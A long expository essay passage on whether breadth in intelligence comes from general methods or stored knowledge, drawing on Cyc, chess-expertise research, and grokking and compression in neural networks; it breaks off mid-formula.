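Here $\forall$ means "for every", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies", so the statement covers every human parent and each of their children. Suppose someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. A logical reasoner can assume that the person is not smiling and look for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, seeing a loved one accomplish something makes people happy, and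 happy people smile. So the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption. The answer is therefore yes, and the chain of steps is the explanation.

Variables such as $x$ and $y$ let one statement cover many cases. Cyc would need about a hundred million separate rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Its staff instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one lies within the other. Lenat and Marcus credit generalizations of this kind with keeping the work to a few million person-hours. Hand-written knowledge can be broad, and a well-chosen rule can save as much storage as column addition does.

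Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so they can support conflicting conclusions. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque. For Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc finds an argument for each language and chooses Basque because the rule about Vitoria is more specific.

Cyc resolves other contradictions by assigning each statement to a *context*. Jedi exist in its Star Wars context but not in its real-world context. Contexts can inherit from one another, so the context for Canadian professional hockey includes what Cyc contains about hockey in general. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts. Contexts also keep statements short, since a statement in the context for 2023 doesn't have to repeat the year.

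### The general reasoner that nobody missed

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to see finding correct inferences as the main problem. The obvious tool for this is a general theorem prover, a program that can in principle derive conclusions from any set of statements in CycL. But CycL is nearly as expressive as English, and general reasoning becomes slower as a language becomes more expressive. Lenat and Marcus write that the team fell into the trap of looking for a single algorithm that would be fast for the whole language, and that such an algorithm "probably doesn't exist".

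The team responded by storing the same knowledge in several forms and writing specialized reasoners for them. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Some are quite broad. One handles relations that carry over from link to link, such as location (Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, and so on up to the Milky Way). It works out all the indirect connections in advance and stores them, so it can later answer in one step. Others are much narrower, such as one that solves quadratic equations and one that balances chemical equations.

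Cyc applies the most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem. It then selects again from all its reasoners to work on what remains, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time. If Cyc was too slow in a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps. The team often built another specialized reasoner from their answer.

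Cyc used its general theorem prover only as a last resort. In a footnote to Lenat and Marcus, Lenat reports that over a million queries in a row had timed out after reaching the prover, and that this had been happening for decades. About ten years before the article, the team quietly switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This amounts to an ablation of the general method, and it found no contribution from it. The specialized reasoners had been solving the problems. The selection of problems was unfair to the prover, which received only those that every other reasoner had failed to solve, and it might have solved some of the easier ones. The result also concerns only one kind of general method in one system, and the only public account of it is Lenat's own. Even without the prover, Cyc was more than a collection of 1,100 separate programs,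 because all the reasoners worked on a shared body of knowledge and a common loop passed each partial result back to all of them. The loop does much the same job as the coordinating parts in Drexler's collection of services.

### What outsiders found

Few outsiders have tested Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, questioned it briefly in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that neither its knowledge nor its reasoning was as good as advertised. He had brought a list of test questions, but the session hardly got to them, according to a 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. The post guesses that Cyc covered less than a third of what Lenat's reports had led Pratt to expect. The number of assertions had tripled by 2001, to 1.4 million, but the post doubts that this would have made a qualitative difference.

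We can learn little about the later system from a short session in 1994. Counting assertions doesn't help much either, because, according to the post, the team had cut the database to a quarter of its size shortly before Pratt's visit by removing redundant entries. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years. Cyc's contents included the facts that an apple falls when someone lets go of it and is not bigger than a person.

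Liu's more recent essay, *Cyc*, gives the harshest verdict. Liu calls the essay an obituary and finds no evidence that the system ever had general intelligence, a problem made worse by the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that had taken over the project. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes the essay's estimates of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading and running its own experiments, but by Liu's account this never happened.

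### The case for Cyc

Cyc's defenders point to its customers and its influence. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among those that asked for its help with tasks such as detecting insider trading. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, told the magazine that techniques rooted in the project, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Paying customers are some evidence that Cyc did useful work, but without details of that work, nobody can tell whether its broad common sense mattered or an ordinary expert system would have done as well.

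A better-documented advantage is that people can check Cyc's reasoning, because it records every step of an argument and the source of every rule. Lenat and Marcus describe a project with the Cleveland Clinic that began with statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Many of the links were unreliable, so Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and about ten more steps to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in the records.

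An argument that people can check may still be wrong. If each step of a ten-step argument held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten would hold about 60 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors. They also concede that Cyc was often too slow and that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough.

### Too few rules, or the wrong kind of system?

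Cyc's history fits the view that people cannot write enough rules by hand. The original plan called for 150 person-years from the staff who would enter the articles, but the work took about 13 times that. Hiring more people didn't solve the problem, because larger teams generally produced less in total as their work became less coherent. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can fully convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

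It is harder to argue that a few more years of writing rules would have been enough. The team eventually entered around 30 million rules, 30 times the number once thought sufficient, but Cyc still did not start learning independently as promised. Steady improvement as the database grew would support the idea that Cyc only needed more rules, but no public series of tests shows whether performance improved this way. Some researchers still consider the goal worthwhile. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), written by more than 30 researchers, argues for a new shared knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc.

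Cyc combined narrow rules with many very general statements, and its reasoners shared a common language, so its failure doesn't show that narrow rules are incapable of breadth. The failure is at least as much evidence against the hope that explicit knowledge and logical deduction would together produce general intelligence. A fairer test of rules alone would need a way to acquire them without human authors, as language models do when they learn from data. Lenat and Marcus conceded in 2023 that chatbots could talk about a far wider range of subjects than Cyc could. If those models mostly learn a very large stock of rules, then writing rules by hand was a large part of Cyc's problem.

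## Chess masters: expertise as stored patterns

Cyc's staff had to write down every rule, whereas human experts learn through years of practice, often without putting what they know into words. Psychologists have studied this kind of expertise closely in chess, where players have precise ratings and positions are easy to record. They have long disagreed about whether masters think further ahead than other players or recognize more of what they see.

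Looking ahead is a general method that a chess player can use in any legal position. The player considers a move, then the opponent's replies, then the answers to those replies. But the number of possible sequences grows very fast. If each position offers about 35 legal moves, there are 35<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.8 billion, ways to play the next three moves for each side. People can examine only a tiny fraction of these, so a player's strength depends heavily on which ones they examine.

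In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players of different strengths choose a move. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), he found no difference in how far ahead they searched or how many positions they considered, though masters may have considered slightly fewer. But masters quickly found good moves to analyse, while weaker players spent much of their time on bad ones.

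De Groot also showed players positions from unfamiliar master games for 2 to 15 seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. His grandmaster placed 93 percent of the pieces correctly, while his weakest subject, a good amateur, placed barely half.

### Sixteen pieces, eight and four

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the experiment with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's success therefore did not come from an unusually good general memory.

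The master did worse than de Groot's masters had, perhaps because some positions came from weaker games or from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from master games, he placed 81 percent of the pieces correctly, compared with 49 percent for the amateur and 33 percent for the beginner. He recognized four of the nine positions within a second but remembered them hardly any better than the other five, so he was not just recalling games he had studied.

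### How pauses reveal chunks

Short-term memory holds only about seven items. In Chase and Simon's explanation, an item can be a *chunk*, a familiar pattern that a person stores in long-term memory and recognizes as one unit. Short-term memory needs to hold only a label for each chunk, and the player uses the label to retrieve the pieces. Five chunks of four or five pieces each would be enough to rebuild most of a position.

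To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view. They assumed that a player took in one chunk with each glance. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance, but usually took longer if they looked back at the position. In the memory task, players could not look back, so Chase and Simon treated any pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

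They checked this rule against the relations between pieces. Two pieces that a player placed in quick succession often stood next to each other, defended each other, or had the same colour and type. Pieces placed on either side of a long pause were related about as often as chance would predict. The relations between pieces that players copied after one glance were also very similar to those between pieces that they recalled within two seconds of each other, with a correlation of 0.89. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks fell into three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, the usual defences around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

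If short-term memory has a fixed number of places, stronger players should recall larger chunks but not more of them. The master's first chunks were larger, but he also recalled more chunks, nearly eight per position against five or six for the others. A later explanation is that a hand can hold only about six pieces, so a player who recalled a larger chunk had to pause to pick up more pieces, and the researchers counted the chunk as two. *Expert Chess Memory*, which replicated the experiment on a computer, supported the two-second rule but found that masters used substantially larger chunks. In *Chunks in expert memory*, the same players used both a physical board and a computer, and in most cases they recalled no more than three chunks.

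### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that stored chess patterns and attempted the recall task. It identified each pattern through a series of tests, such as which piece stood on a certain square, and each answer determined the next test. The program recalled more than good amateurs but less than masters. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from its results to estimate that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 100,000 stored patterns. People usually quote 50,000, which is roughly the number of words an educated person knows.

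The range is so wide partly because recall improves slowly as the store grows. In a later simulation by Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, the percentage of pieces recalled, $P$, closely followed

$$P = a + b \log N,$$

where $N$ is the number of chunks and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in the store adds the same number of percentage points. On such a curve, a small error in measuring a master's recall becomes a large error in the number of chunks.

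Estimates also depend on what counts as a separate pattern. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that about 2,500 would be enough if players stored patterns without regard to colour or location. A king behind three pawns would then be the same chunk on either side of the board. To test this, Gobet and Simon showed 25 players ordinary and mirrored positions. A left-to-right reflection keeps every attack and defence but moves the pieces to different squares. It reduced recall from 77 to 63 percent among masters and from about 35 to 28 percent among good amateurs. Reflections that only exchanged the roles of White and Black made no reliable difference.

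The left-to-right reflection lowered recall by an average of 10.3 percentage points across all the players. It lowered recall by 11.4 points in a computer model whose chunks all specified exact squares. This is good evidence that location matters, as it should, because a knight controls eight squares in the middle of the board but may control only four at the edge. The experiment does not confirm the figure of 50,000, however. Players still remembered reflected positions far better than random ones, and Gobet and Simon allow that players may also store more abstract patterns, which take longer to apply.

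Gobet and Simon's model takes about eight seconds to learn a new pattern, or chunk, so learning 50,000 would take about 111 hours, yet chess mastery takes around ten years. Gobet explains that part of the difference arises because players must also learn what the patterns mean and which moves and plans suit them.

### Patterns with blanks to fill in

When the psychologist Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before recalling a position and gave some of them another task, recall fell by only 6 to 8 percent. Finding the best move in a different position also did little harm. If the original position had filled short-term memory with chunks, these distractions should have pushed some of them out. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. The stronger players recalled more pieces than the original theory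 predicted.

Gobet and Simon proposed that frequently used chunks develop into *templates*. A template has a fixed core, often about a dozen pieces from a familiar opening, and slots for details that vary. A master who recognizes the opening retrieves the core and fills the slots with details such as the location of a rook. In an example from Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, a template that their program learned has 13 pieces in its core, and the program adds five more by filling slots, so a single item in short-term memory stands for 18 pieces. Filling a slot takes the program a quarter of a second, far less than learning a new chunk.

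The slots let one template fit many positions, much as variables let one Cyc rule cover many cases. A master's knowledge is therefore more flexible than a list of fixed patterns, although each template still applies only to a particular type of position.

The speed of masters' recall fits this account. Gobet and Simon showed 20 players positions for between 1 and 60 seconds and fitted the results with the curve

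$$P = 100 - Be^{-c(t-1)}.$$

Here $P$ is the percentage of pieces a player recalls after $t$ seconds. The player recalls $100 - B$ percent after one second, and $c$ measures how quickly the player recalls the rest. According to the curve, masters recall 71 percent after one second and 95 percent after five. Good amateurs recall 25 percent and 34 percent, and need about a minute to reach 89 percent. The masters differed a good deal, so their curve is only approximate.

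Masters remember random positions somewhat better than weaker players do, although Chase and Simon's results from three players had suggested little or no difference. Gobet reports that across about a dozen experiments, masters placed an average of 5.5 pieces after five seconds, against 2.6 for the weakest players. Few of the experiments had enough players to detect such a small difference reliably. A larger store of patterns explains the difference well, because two or three randomly placed pieces sometimes form a familiar pattern, and a master knows more patterns. The difference is harder to explain if masters remember only general descriptions, such as the name of an opening, since random positions don't fit any of them.

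### How much skill survives without time to think?

In Chase and Simon's theory, the patterns that help masters remember positions also help them choose moves. Recognizing a weakness near the opponent's king, for example, may bring a particular attack to mind, much as satisfied conditions in MYCIN led to a conclusion. The player then looks ahead to check whether the attack works. Holding rejected this account and argued that masters win because they search more and better, judge the resulting positions more accurately, and know more general principles.

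Fast games help compare the two views because they leave less time for search. Five-minute games allow less than 5 percent of the normal time, but in three samples of tournaments, results at this speed accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' overall ratings. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* cites this as evidence for recognition, along with Garry Kasparov's play against several opponents at once. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon found that a top grandmaster's rated skill was only slightly lower when he played about six grandmasters at once than in normal tournaments.

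Whether Kasparov's decline was slight is debatable, since he lost about 100 rating points, enough at the time to move him from first to around tenth in the world. The 81 percent figure doesn't measure how much thinking improves play, because if lack of time made everyone worse by the same amount, the ranking of players would not change. Fast games also still allow some search, since a strong player can look a few moves ahead in seconds. These results show that much of the difference between players persists at high speed, but they don't show how good the players' moves would be without any search.

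Moxley and colleagues (2012) measured more directly how much thinking helps. They gave players five minutes on a position and compared the first move each player mentioned with the final choice. Stronger players had better first moves, as the pattern theory predicts, but in complex positions players at all levels tended to improve on their first move. The first moves may not have come from recognition alone, because players often spend a couple of minutes exploring a position before they propose anything.

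Neuroscience News reports, however, that faster moves in professional games tend to be better, even after allowing for the difficulty of the position and time pressure. This is not evidence that thinking does harm, because players decide for themselves when to stop. If a good move comes to mind and passes a quick check, they play it, and if every candidate has problems, they keep looking. A slow move is therefore often a sign that the player found the position hard. Silicon Canals reports that players with more time for the whole game made better moves, although the moves on which they spent longest tended to be worse.

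Quick judgement also works better for some decisions than others. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) found that weaker players had more trouble with tactics, which involve short-term threats, than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. Players can make a strategic choice from a general sense of where the pieces belong, but a tactical choice can fail because they overlooked a single reply.

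### What pattern mastery costs

Specific patterns help little where they don't occur, even within chess. Bilalić and colleagues compared players' performance on positions from openings they specialized in and openings they did not play. The players did better in their own openings by about one standard deviation in skill, roughly the difference between a grandmaster and a master.

Chess training helps even less outside chess. Sala and Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons for children and found small to moderate gains in school subjects and mental tests. The gains tended to be smallest in the best-designed studies, such as those that compared chess with another new activity, so much of the apparent benefit may come from the novelty of the lessons or the extra attention. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this doesn't mean practice at one task improves the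 rest.

A familiar pattern can also hide a better answer. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles that involved measuring out water with jugs of different sizes. One method solved the first five puzzles. The next looked similar but required a different method, and many people declared it impossible. People who had not seen the earlier puzzles solved it easily. Similarly, when a chess position contains both a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one, even experts often miss the shorter one. The strongest players make this mistake least often, so more knowledge does not simply make people more rigid.

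### When to trust a stored pattern

According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, people learn useful patterns from experience only when feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable. Chess meets these conditions unusually well. The rules never change, similar positions recur, and a player who overlooks a threat may lose a piece on the next move. Feedback on strategy is slower, because a misplaced pawn may not matter until 20 moves later, but players can study the game afterwards.

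Someone who forecasts political events decades ahead has neither advantage. They may gain experience and confidence without learning any reliable patterns, and feeling sure of a judgement is poor evidence that it is accurate. The success of chess masters is therefore a reason to trust expert intuition in fields with similar regularities and feedback, but not expert intuition in general.

The evidence from chess supports a combination of stored patterns and slower general methods. A large store of patterns explains why masters see so much in a few seconds and why good moves come to mind early. Players can also look ahead, which often improves on their first idea, and they have other general methods for unfamiliar material. Gobet and Simon found that players shown random boards sometimes recalled groups of six or seven pieces that did not occur in normal games. They suggest that players described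 such groups to themselves, for example as three white pawns on a diagonal that starts in the corner. This takes several places in short-term memory and is much less efficient than recognizing a chunk, but it works for arrangements the player has never seen.

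## Modular addition: a network that replaces memory with an algorithm

Chess players build skill by storing more patterns, but training a neural network on a small arithmetic task can replace stored answers with a single method. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a vacation. The network had memorized its examples long before, but with further training it also began to correctly answer questions it had never seen. This late change is known as *grokking*, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

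In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. The task was addition modulo 113, which uses the numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 from any larger sum, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs (113 × 113) and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size.

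The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. A table of the training pairs doesn't include answers for the other 70 percent, so the network must have contained more than a table.

### Numbers as angles

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hour hand passes 12 and starts again. The network adds in much the same way, on several clocks with 113 positions each. On the clock with frequency $k$, adding 1 moves the hand $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 113 moves the hand exactly $k$ full turns, back to where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113 separately.

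The first stage of the network converts each number into a position on the circle, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The next stages combine the positions of the two numbers according to the angle-addition formulas from school trigonometry. With $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, these are

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\,\cos y + \cos x\,\sin y.$$

Because $x + y = w_k(a+b)$, this gives the position of the sum. The last stage compares that position with each possible answer $c$ and gives it the score

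$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so 37 gets the highest score for 100 + 50.

A single clock would leave very little margin for error. With $k = 14$, eight steps cover 112/113 of a turn, so the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 37. The network adds the scores from five clocks, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k = 35$, the answer 45 scores −0.99. If all five clocks counted equally, 45 would total about 1.4 and 37 would total 5.

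Five such cosines account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by ablation, measuring the *loss*, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent, so the parts outside the algorithm were slightly harmful.

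Like the bag of heuristics for 47 + 38, this network adds up points for each possible answer. But its method can reasonably be called an algorithm, because every clock applies to every pair of numbers and the three stages follow in a fixed order. The algorithm is limited, since the network has no input for the modulus and would have to learn new angles to add modulo 114.

### What happened before the jump

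Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they went back and tracked them through training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training answers without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, the circular mechanism grew and the network came to rely on it for the training answers, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as *weight decay* removed the memorized answers. Weight decay is a standard part of training that continually pulls the parameters towards zero.

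The network therefore changed gradually internally, although the change looked sudden in its answers. For thousands of passes, someone who tested only those answers would have concluded that the network was only memorizing.

### Pizzas and other methods

Networks can solve the same task in other ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied the strength of *attention*, which controls how a transformer combines information from different positions in the input. A network with ordinary attention used the clock method. When they fixed the attention to treat all positions alike, they found a different method, which they call the pizza.

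The pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 11 + 7 all come to 6, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from 3 to 9. To find the sum, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This doesn't work for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score for each answer has an extra factor that reflects this weakness:

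$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle at a time, this formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right with a single circle and 91.4 percent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. This resembles a bag of heuristics more closely, since several rules that fail on different sums compensate for one another.

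*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a whole number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Only 11, for example, leaves remainders of 2 and 1. Similarly, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and together the groups identify the right one. One of the rules for 47 + 38 also favoured evenly spaced answers, those ending in 5. At this level of description, the algorithm differs from the bag of heuristics mainly by covering every case with a few rules of the same form.

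Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the methods these networks use for later study. A network with high accuracy on unseen pairs has found some regularity, but it may not use the method a mathematician would choose.

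### How many bits does a sum need?

A common argument for general procedures is that they take little space to write down. The *description length* of some data is the number of bits needed to write down a rule plus the bits needed to record whatever the rule fails to predict. An elaborate rule may take more bits to write down than it saves.

Recording one of 113 possible answers takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so a full table of modular sums, with 12,769 entries, takes about 87,000 bits. Because $a + b$ equals $b + a$, the table could leave out nearly half the entries, which is already a small step from storage to rules. A line of code such as "(a+b) % 113", where "%" takes the remainder, needs fewer than 100 bits at eight bits per character. This excludes the bits needed to define the programming language, but that is a fixed number that many programs can share. If the line gave wrong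 answers for 100 pairs, each exception could be listed using about 13.6 bits for the pair and 6.8 for its answer. The list would add roughly 2,000 bits, so the rule with its exceptions would still be far shorter than the table.

The published dimensions of Nanda and colleagues' network, though, imply about 227,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, writing them all out would take more than 7 million bits, over 80 times as many as the table. The network is compact only in the sense that most of this detail doesn't affect its answers.

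*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measures a network's complexity by how far it can be compressed without losing what matters. On modular multiplication, complexity rose while the network memorized and fell sharply as it began to generalize. A network trained without regularization, such as weight decay, stayed complex and never generalized. *Grokking as Compression* (2023), using a different measure, also found that complexity fell between memorization and generalization on three small tasks. These results support the link between compression and grokking, but they don't explain why training compresses the network.

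### Why training stops relying on memory

Even after a network gets every training pair right, it can lower its loss by becoming more confident. This means higher scores for the right answers, which usually require larger parameters. Weight decay works against this. Training with weight decay in effect minimizes

$$\text{prediction loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

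Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small parameters. If a memorizing circuit and a general one both give the right answers, training gradually shifts the network toward the more efficient one. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store another answer for each extra pair, while the general circuit already covers that pair.

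To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. As the data grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores, while networks that used the general method did not. Below some critical amount of data, then, memorizing should take smaller parameters than the general method, and a network that has already grokked should lose its algorithm if training continues on too few pairs. When they continued training such networks on smaller sets, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100 percent to near zero once the set was small enough, and the threshold did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near the threshold, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at middling accuracy, apparently with a mixture of both circuits.

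Varma and colleagues predicted the results before anyone had seen them, which is good reason to believe the explanation. They acknowledge that it is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. They suspect that the training procedure itself has a similar effect.

The number of parameters a circuit requires is also a different measure from its length in bits. By the count above, the line of code becomes shorter than a list of answers after fewer than 20 pairs. The critical size in these experiments was somewhat below the 1,500 to 2,050 pairs used in the 200 runs, so the networks needed far more data before the general method had an advantage over memorizing.

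### Prediction as compression

The argument extends from sums to everything a language model predicts. If a model assigns probability $p$ to the next symbol, a suitable code can record that symbol in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions produce smaller files. A symbol with probability one half takes one bit, and a symbol with probability one in a thousand takes about ten.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor based on this connection. It considers every program that reproduces the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Marcus Hutter later based a theory of ideal general agents on this predictor. Eric Baum argued that a mind works because it is a compact program. In his view, the program is far smaller than the experience it accounts for, so it has to exploit structure in the world that also holds for new problems.

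In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) found that Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, compressed samples of recorded speech to 16.4 percent of their size and pieces of images to 43.4 percent. The specialized formats FLAC and PNG compressed them to 30.3 and 58.5 percent. These figures leave out the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Chinchilla would have to compress roughly 1,000 gigabytes of speech to save that much space over FLAC. The result therefore shows that learning from text produced predictive methods that also work on sound and images, but not that the model is a short description of either.

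A network that stores a separate policy of $m$ bits for each of $N$ tasks needs $Nm$ bits. A search procedure that takes $S$ bits once, plus $g$ bits per task to specify the goal, is shorter when $N$ exceeds $S/(m-g)$, provided $g < m$. The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which search is favored once there are enough different situations, has the same form. They add that the best chess programs of the time combined hand-written search with learned heuristics, and that a network trained to play well without hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

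The argument supports shared procedures in general better than it supports search. Column addition, for example, is a compact procedure that involves no search. Like the toy model, the calculation ignores heuristics that serve many tasks.

### Where the compression argument is weak

Ordinary training doesn't minimize description length. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) studied formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as any number of a's followed by equally many b's. They started some networks with parameters that solved the task perfectly. Further training with the usual penalties on large parameters, or with no penalty, pushed them away from that solution. When the penalty was instead on description length, the perfect solutions scored better than approximations.

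Such a penalty is hard to use. Changing a parameter from 0.5 to 0.50013 barely affects its size but can greatly increase the number of digits needed to write it down. According to *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), this creates an irregular surface "hostile to gradient methods", the step-by-step adjustments used to train almost all networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have training objectives that would compress any data optimally, to within a fixed number of bits, as computing resources grow. It also reports that these objectives may be hard to optimize.

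Large networks also have plenty of room to memorize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, using half of all pairs as training data. From tests with random answers, they estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For modulus 113, the training answers take about 43,000 bits, so around 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize them.

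Some networks above that size generalized immediately instead of memorizing first. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. Larger networks memorize faster because the same data fill a smaller fraction of their capacity. Grokking begins at roughly the size where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. Across ten moduli, the sizes at this crossing point had almost the same order as the observed starting sizes, but were typically 48 percent too high. In these experiments, spare capacity mostly determined whether a network memorized before generalizing, and didn't prevent large networks from generalizing.

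A short program may also be too slow, as exhaustive search is in chess. A transformer runs a fixed number of steps for each token it produces, so in a single pass it can only use methods that fit within those steps. The circle algorithm suits a transformer because it needs few stages and handles all its frequencies in parallel.

### Does grokking happen in large language models?

The small networks trained on the same few thousand pairs thousands of times, whereas language models train on most of their text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking at ten points in the training of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it fell and stayed low. They matched groups of these texts with similar test questions in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge.

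Performance on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model learned later. This happened at different times for different groups, so there was no single jump for the whole model. Even within a group, the evidence for a sudden jump is weak, because Li and colleagues had sorted the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which partly accounts for a rise at that point.

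The evidence from inside the model is more informative. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. After the loss levelled off, different texts passed through increasingly similar sequences of experts. This is consistent with a move from separate storage towards shared processing, though the same expert can perform different computations on two texts.

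### Breadth as a long list of skills

A model can also become broad by learning one skill after another. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that networks learn indivisible units, or *quanta*, each of which might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. The theory is meant to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly.

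Suppose that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that quantum number $k$ matters for a share $p_k = k^{-(\alpha+1)}/Z$ of all predictions, where $Z$ makes the shares add up to 1. On those predictions, the loss is $B$ before the network learns the quantum and $A$ afterwards. A network that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has the average loss

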